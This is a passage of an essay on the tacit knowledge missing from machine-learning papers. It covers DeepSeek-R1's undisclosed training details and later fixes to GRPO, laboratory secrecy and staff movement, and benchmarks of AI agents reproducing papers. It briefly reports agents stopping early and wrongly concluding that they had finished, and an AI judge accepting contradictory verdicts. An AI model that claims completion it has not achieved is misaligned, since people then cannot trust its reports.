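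The revised paper also describes the training questions by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 programming contest problems. It explains how DeepSeek made the readable examples for R1's first stage. R1-Zero wrote solutions, a filter kept the correct ones, and annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. Another model then imitated the rewritten solutions, and people checked the results.

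The DeepSeek-R1 paper puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, but this excludes the cost of pretraining the model they were built on. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining, which implies that pretraining cost about $5.4 million at the same rental price. Readers did not have to pay for pretraining, because DeepSeek had also released the pretrained weights.

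The supplement compares GRPO with PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well an answer is going. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its constants was set to 0.95, the default in most public code, but nearly matched it when the constant was set to 1.0. A reader who had tested PPO only with the default could easily have credited GRPO with an advantage that came mostly from PPO's poorly chosen constant.

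### Errors that nobody had noticed

Readers needed some information that DeepSeek probably did not have either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found two biases in GRPO's formula. The R1 paper prints the formula in a compressed form that treats each answer as a unit. The full version, from an earlier DeepSeek paper, works token by token and divides each answer's contribution by its length.

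Suppose the two wrong answers in the earlier example have 200 and 2,000 tokens. Each has an advantage of −1, so each token of the short answer gets a penalty of 1/200 and each token of the long one gets 1/2,000. The model therefore learns to write longer wrong answers. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's steadily lengthening answers as a sign that it was learning to reason more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias toward longer wrong answers could explain part of the increase.

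They found the same division in the PPO code of five popular public projects, although PPO's formula does not contain it. In some of this code, the error predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so dividing by length is harmless. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) confirms the length bias in separate experiments and finds that training on wrong answers contributes much of it.

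The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about four. If eight are right, the factor is two. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In a test on a small model, it matched GRPO's accuracy and made the wrong answers much shorter.

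Readers also found that the template DeepSeek wrapped around each question could mislead them, even though the R1 paper prints it in full. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting model for replications, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given the bare questions and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions brought a smaller version of the model to about 40% whichever template researchers used. A team that started with the wrong template would therefore have seen a large improvement, but most of it would only have recovered points the model had lost by using that template.

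### Which of the details matter?

By autumn 2025 there were many proposed repairs, and most had support only from small experiments. Khatri and colleagues compared them using more than 400,000 processor-hours, about four times what DeepSeek had spent on R1-Zero, though on newer processors. They described each training run by the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the share of test problems solved after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, doubling the computing from $C_{\text{mid}}$ takes the run from 50% to 80% of its total gain.

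The curve separates changes that raise the model's maximum performance from changes that only help it get there sooner. Three ways of handling the standard deviation, including GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's, performed about equally well. So Liu and colleagues had found a real flaw in the formula, but correcting this part of it made little difference to the scores.

Numerical precision mattered much more. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The clip depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort the update. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had traced the worst of the mismatch to the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues computed that layer in 32 bits in both programs, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain was larger than the variation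 between repeated runs of their final recipe, which was only about 0.02.

But how much a fix helps depends on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals hardly changed the performance ceiling, including going back to 16-bit arithmetic in the last layer, although the 32-bit version still helped a larger model. They also found that some methods look better in short runs but end up worse in long ones, so a reader with a small budget can pick the wrong method even after a careful experiment.

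By November 2026 the repairs had become standard teaching. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents DAPO, Dr. GRPO and a third method, RLOO, as a toolbox of methods that each change one or two terms of GRPO. It still recommends dropping the standard deviation, despite the results of Khatri and colleagues. Its explanation, that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, is also slightly off, because this holds only for the rare answer in the group. With one right answer in 16, that answer's advantage is 3.9, but the average size across all 16 is 0.48. In an evenly split group, every advantage has size 1.

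RLOO was published in early 2024, nearly a year before the R1 paper. It compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. In the example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other three answers average 1/3, so the first answer's advantage is 2/3. Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 1/2. For a fixed group size, the two advantages always differ by the same factor, so the methods are nearly the same. Readers of the R1 paper could have looked up this part of the correction, but they did not yet know that anything needed correcting. The Glasgow physicists had been in much the same position with the 1985 book that recommended greasing the thread.

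### Withheld or unrecognised?

| Missing from the January paper | Who supplied it, and when | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, group size, batch sizes, drift penalty | DeepSeek, after 8 months | Withheld |
| The training questions | Yu and colleagues released their own after 2 months; DeepSeek described its set after 8 | Withheld |
| How to treat overlong answers and uninformative questions | Yu and colleagues, after 2 months | Unclear |
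| Length bias | Liu and colleagues, after 2 months | Probably unrecognised |
| The template's effect on other models | Liu and colleagues, after 2 months | Probably unrecognised |
| Precision of the last layer | MiniMax, during 2025; Khatri and colleagues measured its effect after 9 months | Probably unrecognised |

The first two rows are the clearest, because DeepSeek later wrote the information down without apparent difficulty. The third is uncertain, because DeepSeek may have used similar remedies without mentioning them, or its higher length limit may have prevented some of the problems. For the last three, the main evidence is that other experts had missed the same things. DeepSeek's training code is still private, so outsiders can't check whether it contained these errors.

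The settings DeepSeek withheld seem to have mattered least. Yu and colleagues guessed several of them correctly and passed DeepSeek's score six months before DeepSeek published the settings. Readers had to discover the harder problems by watching a training run go wrong, and this well-equipped team solved enough of them to pass that score in about two months. The delay was short, but it applies to one mathematics test and a 32-billion-parameter model, while R1 has 671 billion parameters and went through three more stages of training.

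### Copying the model's answers instead

Readers who only wanted a model that could reason did not have to solve any of these problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without applying reinforcement learning to it. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 47 when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead.

DeepSeek did not publish the examples, but anyone with enough processors could run R1 and generate more. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a public project to build "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline", includes scripts for generating such data and for training. OpenAI had prevented people from generating such data with o1 by hiding its chains of thought.

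## Is the missing know-how withheld or unwritable, and how does it leave a laboratory?

Training on R1's answers gives a team much of the model's behaviour but little of DeepSeek's skill. How that skill might reach outsiders depends on why it was missing from the paper. If a laboratory is keeping a secret, one departing engineer or one uploaded file can reveal it. Knowledge that nobody can put into words has to pass between people working side by side, as it did between Moscow and Glasgow.

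Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes Collins's 2010 book as mainly an attempt to separate tacit knowledge that people could in principle make fully explicit from knowledge that is inescapably tacit. The five kinds of tacit knowledge in Collins's earlier sapphire article are easier to apply to a training run because they describe what one laboratory fails to pass on to another.

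### Collins's five kinds in machine learning

Four of the five kinds have fairly clear examples among the models already described. The best candidate for the fifth comes from *Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* (2023), which reports interviews with 19 practitioners about the hard-to-transfer know-how they use to build datasets.

| Kind | Example | What it took to write it down |
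|---|---|---|
| Concealed | DeepSeek left the learning rate and the number of answers per question out of its first R1 paper | A few numbers, which DeepSeek published eight months later |
| Mismatched salience | The GPT-3 paper gave 0.95 for one of Adam's constants, but not what that value protected against | A short explanation, after other researchers had studied loss spikes |
| Ostensive | Experienced engineers can often tell from a graph of the loss whether a run will recover | Annotated graphs, which Bekman and Foreman put in a public handbook |
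| Unrecognised | Programmers divided by the length of each answer, which taught models to write longer wrong answers | A correction to one formula, once Liu and colleagues had noticed the problem |
| Uncognised | Possibly, a practitioner's sense of what data a model needs | Nobody has fully done so |

The constant in the second row resembles the short thread in the Russian drawing, because readers could see the right value but could not tell that it mattered. The OPT and BigScience engineers moved towards that value only once their runs were in trouble.

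Ostensive knowledge is easier to publish in machine learning than it was in Glasgow. Nobody could print the faint ring of grease that a physicist there judged by eye. A loss curve is already a picture, so a reader of the handbook sees exactly what the engineer saw. Most of the field's apparatus is text and numbers, which people can copy perfectly. A reader still needs to look at many curves before the patterns become familiar.

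The fifth row is weak. The interviewers found that data work depends on its context, on the people who do it and on an understanding of the model that will use the data. But practitioners could evidently say something about this when asked, and the interviewers hoped to turn more of it into explicit methods. Much of it may therefore be knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down. Collins adds that everything people write down rests on abilities they can't explain, such as speaking a language. That helps to explain why a training paper is useless to someone outside the field, but it can't explain much of the difference between two laboratories of trained engineers.

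Very little of the documented know-how looks unwritable. It is more useful to distinguish what a laboratory knowingly leaves out from what it hasn't noticed, because managers can decide to release or protect only the first kind.

### How much of the gap is secrecy?

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, explicitly withheld details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The GPT-3 paper had supplied most of these details three years earlier.

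Laboratories had also been delaying papers. Cottier estimated, with low confidence, that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner if it had started on the paper as soon as training ended, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Safety was again part of the reason. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind kept Gopher's code, data and weights private to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment work.

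By 2025 the commercial motive was stronger. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had begun vetting papers more strictly. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, in 2017. These accounts come from unnamed staff, and an embargo only postpones publication, but six months is longer than the gap of about four months between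 the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Developers were especially reluctant to describe their training data and computing. The index covers only things a company could report if it wanted to, so a low score is a sign of withholding rather than of tacit knowledge.

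Some of these secrets may be very short. In March 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He did not explain the figure, but a few lines that cut the computing for a billion-dollar training run by 10% would save $100 million the first time anyone used them. Amodei was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the value of what spies might take. The length matters more here than the value, because an engineer could learn a few lines of code without spending weeks beside a colleague and carry them out of the building from memory.

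Most of what the leading laboratories leave out of their papers is now deliberately withheld, but this secrecy seems to hold capable rivals back less than that would suggest. Cottier estimated that full knowledge of GPT-3's settings would have saved about 8% of the computing, and the ByteDance and Tsinghua team passed DeepSeek's score on one test before DeepSeek disclosed its settings. These cases are biased toward less valuable secrets, however, because outsiders can judge a secret's value only after it comes out, and companies presumably guard the most valuable ones longest. Amodei's few lines of code could be worth far more than DeepSeek's learning rate.

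Rivals can sometimes catch up despite the missing know-how. Google announced a model that roughly matched GPT-4 nine months after GPT-4's release, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the method. Google's engineers must have worked out the missing parts, found substitutes for them or learned them from a source other than the report.

### What leaves with the staff

Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues from the same group. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they were among the first to accept that models get predictably better with more computing and data. They had measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. Anthropic's founders therefore already trusted the trend, while someone who learned of it from OpenAI's papers still had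 to decide whether to believe it.

Amodei also said that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT launched. Outsiders first saw Claude match ChatGPT three to four months after that launch. If Amodei is right, Anthropic already had a comparable model and can't have needed OpenAI's announcement to build it. His account is the only evidence for this. The founders also had money and ability as well as experience, so nobody can say how much their years at OpenAI helped. Still, a new company had reached the front of the field within about two years.

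Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of the team at Character.ai, a chatbot company. Shazeer was a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, which anyone can read. In June 2026 Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding program AlphaFold, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. The price Google paid suggests that employers expect something from an author that they couldn't get from the paper. It is a poor measure of tacit knowledge, though, because a company that pays this much also wants the person's future ideas and wants to keep the person from joining a rival.

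Lawsuits give a narrower view of what employers fear losing. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to new jobs there. The complaint concerned eight people. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter.

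Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there (quoted in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June. xAI may not amend it again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Both rulings concerned what xAI had alleged about OpenAI, so they did not settle whether any employee took anything. xAI has separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

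Lin held in June that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging the theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A company that learns a specific secret this way might still break the law. But much of an experienced engineer's know-how would be hard to list in a complaint, such as which warning signs to ignore or which promising methods never work at full size. A new employer can benefit from this know-how without receiving a file, and the laser builders learned from their hosts in much the same way.

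At least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with Cottier that information also sometimes leaks between peers, without anyone changing jobs. He found no confirmed theft of a model like GPT-3, and two people who worked on security at Anthropic could not think of a real case of someone stealing a machine learning model. That was in 2022, when such models were worth less, and a fully successful theft would have gone undetected.

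### Skill in public code and manuals

Engineers can also put their skill into a program, so that others can benefit from that skill without learning it. Nvidia first published Megatron-LM in September 2019, as the code for an 8-billion-parameter model based largely on GPT-2. By 2022, a significant part of the code behind OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo came from Megatron-LM. As far as Cottier could tell, all of these except OPT also used DeepSpeed, Microsoft's public software for training large models on many processors. One of the Brown students who had copied GPT-2 later said that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it.

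Engineers who had to modify these tools were less enthusiastic. Sid Black, one of the main contributors to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that both were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, though Megatron-LM was "really fast" and Black was glad to have them. Users also had to know which files to trust. Megatron-LM's default for the starting weights had crippled BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model, even though a script in the same collection contained a suitable value.

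Stas Bekman, who had worked on BLOOM, later put much of this experience into the handbook that includes *Resources*. Its chapters cover programs that hang across several servers, overflow in 16-bit numbers, the choice of starting weights, and recovery from hardware faults. BigScience had struggled with most of these problems before any such book existed. Readers can now look them up if they recognise which problem they have.

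Fully open projects go further. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and logs of its OLMo models along with the weights, and the K2 Team did the same for K2-Horizon. Someone training a similar model can then compare each stage of their run with a run that worked. The laser builders had to travel to another laboratory to make that kind of comparison. These projects can't reveal the tricks that companies keep private, but they reduce how much a newcomer has to learn before guessing at them.

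By training on another model's answers, a team can reproduce that model's behaviour without learning how its engineers achieved it, much as one British laboratory obtained a working laser by buying it. This works only to the extent that the answers display the ability, so when OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, it withheld material that other teams could have trained on as well as an explanation. The team also still has to learn how to train a better model than the one it copied.

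### The diffusion cascade

Each of these releases makes the next one easier. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models speeds up the spread of a large model that its developer never released. He scored four kinds of release from 1 to 5 by how much they had contributed so far.

| What others publish | Score | Example | What a team still has to do |
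|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised software | 5 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | Pay for nearly all the computing |
| Details spread over many papers | 4 | A 2021 paper by researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere on splitting a model among thousands of processors | Collect the details and find out which ones apply |
| Smaller models of similar design | 3 | GPT-2, and the smaller OPT models | Train the large model from scratch |
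| Datasets | 3 | The Pile, a text collection behind GPT-NeoX-20B and part of OPT-175B | Choose and filter the final mixture |

The history of Megatron-LM shows how the steps connect. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019, and Nvidia's engineers used it to build a larger model and released their code as Megatron-LM. OpenAI then kept its tools for training GPT-3 private, but the 2021 paper and a new version of Megatron-LM supplied much of what was missing. Meta and BigScience built on the code, and their logbooks later helped others avoid the same failures, though none of these groups published GPT-3's full recipe.

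Cottier's scores are personal judgments based on a handful of models from 2020 to 2022. Smaller models score only 3 partly because the developers of all nine models he studied in depth had described the designs in papers anyway. After companies stopped publishing their designs, a downloadable model with a similar design probably became more useful to outsiders. For example, DeepSeek's pretrained weights spared readers of the R1 paper most of the cost of repeating the work.

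Overall, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the greatest help to developers, followed by donated computing and then public tools. Publicity conveys no know-how, since it only shows people that the work is worth attempting. This fits DeepMind and Google, which already had the skill, better than groups like EleutherAI, which had the motive from the start.

A cascade of publications by others limits what one laboratory can achieve by leaving details out of its own paper. OpenAI's silence about its tools probably delayed others, because somebody had to rebuild them. But the people who rebuilt them had their own reasons to publish, and most reviewers would not have seen a toolkit or an 8-billion-parameter model as dangerous.

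### Does the know-how wear out?

This evidence can be read in two ways. One is that tacit know-how in software is short-lived, because engineers can write it down exactly, copy it for free and correct it in public. The other is that the leading laboratories always have new tacit knowledge, because each new scale of training brings problems that nobody has met before.

Amodei's own figures support the first view. He told his audience that the cost of producing a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results for less. If a secret divides a laboratory's costs by $a$, and general progress divides everyone's costs by $g$ each year, then a rival who never learns the secret reaches the same cost after

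$$t = \frac{\ln a}{\ln g}$$

years. With $g = 4$, a secret that cuts costs by 10% gives a lead of about four weeks, and one that halves them gives six months. This is generous to outsiders, because part of the progress happens inside laboratories that also keep it secret. It also says only when the rival reaches the laboratory's old position. A laboratory that keeps finding new secrets can stay ahead even though each one soon loses its value.

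Collins supports the second view in the sapphire article, arguing that as long as science develops, new experiments will keep going through a stage in which nobody fully understands them and experimenters pass on some of the necessary skills only tacitly. Large training runs have behaved this way. PaLM and BLOOM both had problems at full size that had not appeared in smaller runs. One researcher who trained large models told Cottier that a team needs enough computing for several attempts, because the first will probably fail. Another would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch used ten times as much computing on experiments as on the final run.

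The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different readers. For someone who wants a model as good as GPT-2, seven years of public code have removed nearly all the guesswork that Leahy faced. Someone trying to match this month's best model has a target that keeps changing and meets problems that no handbook covers yet.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind those of the leading laboratories barely changed between October 2025 and May 2026. The lag should have grown steadily if the laboratories were building up new know-how much faster than it spread, and disappeared if their know-how was losing its value much faster than they replaced it. A fairly steady lag is what one would expect if know-how spreads about as quickly as laboratories create it, though chips, money, hiring and copied answers also affect the lag.

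Missing know-how may therefore continue to give some protection against harmful uses that require the best model in the world, since the laboratories keep producing more of it. If a harmful use requires only a fixed level of ability, the protection lasts until public tools reach that level.

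## Can AI agents work out what a paper leaves out?

Someone still has to apply public code and handbooks, and an AI agent can now do some of that work. An agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for days. If agents can fill in a paper's gaps by themselves, missing know-how will hold outsiders back for less time than the record of human teams suggests. The rate at which competent people succeed is a useful baseline for judging how well agents do this.

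### One engineer and 255 papers

The largest record of this kind comes from one engineer. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to reimplement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed-ups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speed-up passed even if the paper had reported 700-fold. By this standard, Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The slowest took four and a half years of on-and-off work.

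Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they specified their hyperparameters, had more tables, or had fewer equations per page. The year of publication made no difference, although the oldest paper dated from 1984. Readability had the strongest link with success, and Raff reproduced every paper rated "excellent". But the rating depended on how many times Raff had to read a paper before the code seemed complete, so it partly measured how well the reproduction was already going.

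Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. His success rate for the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact works out at 68%. The 50 papers were probably harder than average, because Raff was often writing about a missing or ambiguous detail, and a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying. Still, the difference between papers with and without a reply is very large, and it suggests that the authors often had the missing information and could pass it on in an email.

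Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but recalled unclear notation, missing steps, and "minor" settings that turned out to matter a great deal. Raff rarely suspected that the results were false. These findings reflect one person's background, and many of the methods Raff chose were well known and also explained in lecture notes. A different engineer with different papers might have done much better or worse.

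### What does a score of 93% on PaperBench mean?

OpenAI built a similar test for agents, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), using 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. An agent had to write all the code for a paper's experiments without using the original code, and a fresh machine then ran it. The researchers worked with one author of each paper to divide the task into small requirements, 8,316 in total, that a grader could mark as passed or failed. These covered whether the code looked correct, whether it ran, and whether the results matched the paper's. The score is a weighted share of the requirements passed. Grading by hand took tens of hours per paper, so a language model did most of it. The model agreed fairly well with human graders, scoring 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

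The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%. Most of the agents often stopped early, concluding that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's average rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how people set it up.

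Starace and colleagues also hired eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, and let them use AI assistants. Three people tried each paper. On three papers, their best attempts earned an average of 41.4% of the marks after 48 hours of work, while o1 earned 26.6% on the same papers. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

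In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team reported a PaperBench score of 93.0 for its model Qwen3.8-Max. The team states in a note on the model's Hugging Face page that it used the "Code-Dev" version of the test, which grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it to see whether it produces the paper's results. The score is therefore not directly comparable with the 21.0% of April 2025, and it doesn't show that agents nearly mastered replication in the 16 months between.

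| Model | Reported | Version of PaperBench | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | Full | 21.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | April 2025 | Full | 24.4% |
| o1, unable to stop early | April 2025 | Code only | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | August 2026 | Code only | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Code only | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Code only | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Code only | 90.5% |
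| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Code only | 93.0% |

The closest comparison for Qwen's 93.0% is therefore o1's 43.4%, although the two scores come from different grading models and slightly different instructions to the agents. The improvement is still very large, and models from three developers now score above 80%.

How well these models would do on the full test is harder to say. Starace and colleagues found that the two versions were only weakly correlated. For o1, the line that best fitted the scores on individual papers was

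$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 0.05$$

which would turn 93% into about 47%. That is not a serious forecast for Qwen3.8-Max, since the line describes one much older model and newer ones are probably better at getting their programs to run. It does show how far apart the two versions can be.

There are two other reasons for caution. The authors' code for almost all 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it during training. The test also gives agents clarifications from each paper's authors. Raff had to email for that kind of help and got it only about half the time. PaperBench therefore measures how well an agent can build a system from a paper after its authors have supplied some of the missing details.

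### What an agent learns by running the program

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, studied the gaps themselves. They think of a paper's code as a long list of decisions and ask what an agent has to see before it can make each one correctly. At the start it has only the paper, which they call $R_0$. They then add the code of related papers that it cites ($R_1$), the errors and scores from running the agent's own program ($R_2$), and finally code and test runs from many similar papers ($R_3$). They define tacit knowledge as

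$$K = \{\phi : R_0 \nvdash_A \phi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash_A \phi\}$$

where $\phi$ is a decision, $A$ is the agent, and $R \vdash_A \phi$ means that the agent can make the decision correctly using $R$. In words, tacit knowledge is whatever the agent can't get from the paper alone but can get from everything together. Li and colleagues divide it up using Collins's names for the three types.

| Name | What the agent needs to see | Example |
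|---|---|---|
| Relational | Code from the papers it cites | Which parts the authors reused, and how they changed them |
| Somatic | What happens when its own program runs | Whether the training schedule works |
| Collective | Many programs from the same area | The usual way to prepare the data |

Collins's terms fit only loosely here. His somatic knowledge depends on human bodies and brains, while here the term means debugging. An engineer could write down most of the examples in the table, which would make them relational in Collins's sense. The definition also leaves out anything the agent can't recover even with all the material, so it can't be used to measure how much knowledge of that sort exists. It is still useful for thinking about what a paper reveals, because it refers to a particular agent, and the same paper can hold less tacit knowledge for a better agent.

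Their system, PaperRepro, works through these sources in order. It ranks the cited papers by relevance, decides which pieces of their code it can reuse, which it can adapt and which it must write afresh, and assembles a first program. It then runs the program, compares the result with the published one and fixes the program. To learn common practice, it had earlier reproduced 191 other papers. It kept notes on patterns that recurred in at least half of a group of similar papers and also improved results on separate papers.

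Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series, and data in the form of networks. For each result they computed the gap

$$\frac{|P - \hat{P}|}{\max(P, \hat{P})}$$

between the score $P$ of the authors' code and the score $\hat{P}$ of the agent's. If the official program scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system. It did best on long-term forecasting, at about 3%, and worst on detecting anomalies in time series, at about 25%.

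They also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the recommendation papers, the full system had a gap of 10.8%. The gap rose to 21.8% without the detailed analysis of code from cited papers, to 36.9% without the notes on common practice, and to 49.6% without the chance to run and repair its program. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had also discovered much of what the first R1 paper lacked by watching training runs go wrong.

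An agent that keeps changing a program until its score matches the paper's may not have followed the paper's method. Li and colleagues had experts check for this. The experts gave PaperRepro's code an average of 8.49 out of 10 for how faithfully and completely it followed the paper, compared with 6.23 for the next best system.

On one task, the notes on common practice began with simple rules about keeping data on the same processor, and later included training tricks and advice on simplifying the design. The notes also improved the results of models that had not helped to write them, so an agent had turned habits spread across many programs into written advice that another model could use.

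In a smaller study, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent turned each selected claim in a paper into a target and recorded evidence for it. According to a summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs across four papers. But repeated runs on the same paper produced different targets and different numerical accuracy, so the perfect score depends partly on which targets the agent chose.

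### Two thousand papers in nineteen days

The broadest test ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, when Hugging Face and the research platform AlphaXiv invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%, and verified at least one claim in 51%. In 23% of the papers, an agent's results contradicted or cast doubt on at least one claim. For 242 papers, independent attempts reached conflicting results.

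The agents' 12% is not directly comparable with Raff's rate, which was about five times as high, because Raff could spend years on a paper and counted it as reproduced without confirming every claim. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered each of the first 750 participants $20 to pay for processors. Missing materials and small-scale tests left many claims undecided. But Hugging Face's published rules (2026) made some reproductions easier. If a paper used a commercial language model that was not itself the subject of the research, an agent could substitute an open one of similar ability and still get full marks.

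Another AI system judged the logbooks, giving two points for fully confirming or refuting a claim and one for doing so only at a reduced scale. A reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, recalculated the results from the event's public data. It found that a single model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, and that 405 claims had received both "verified" and "falsified" verdicts. ProCreations' agents had refuted 267 claims, but the judge had accepted confirmations of 142 of them from other participants' agents.

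One of those disagreements concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 on networks of 60 widths and found that the result failed. The other agent tested values from 0.1 to 0.5 at three widths, noticed a problem near 0.66, and attributed it to slow convergence. It could have found the error, but it didn't recognize that 2/3 was the value that mattered most. The judge considered each logbook on its own evidence and accepted both.

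People therefore still had to sort out which verdicts were right. Abid reports that the event exposed real mistakes, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections, but some of the supposed refutations were wrong. An agent can now try to reproduce a paper for a few dollars, but someone who can't check its work may not know whether it succeeded.

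### From copying a result to finding one

A new result also depends on know-how that no finished paper records, such as which experiments to try and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. They gave an agent each paper's main question but not the paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model trained on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

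The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and additional credit for processors. It reviewed the literature, repaired servers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the software that controlled the agent, but the agent solved all the other technical problems itself. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators surveyed expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

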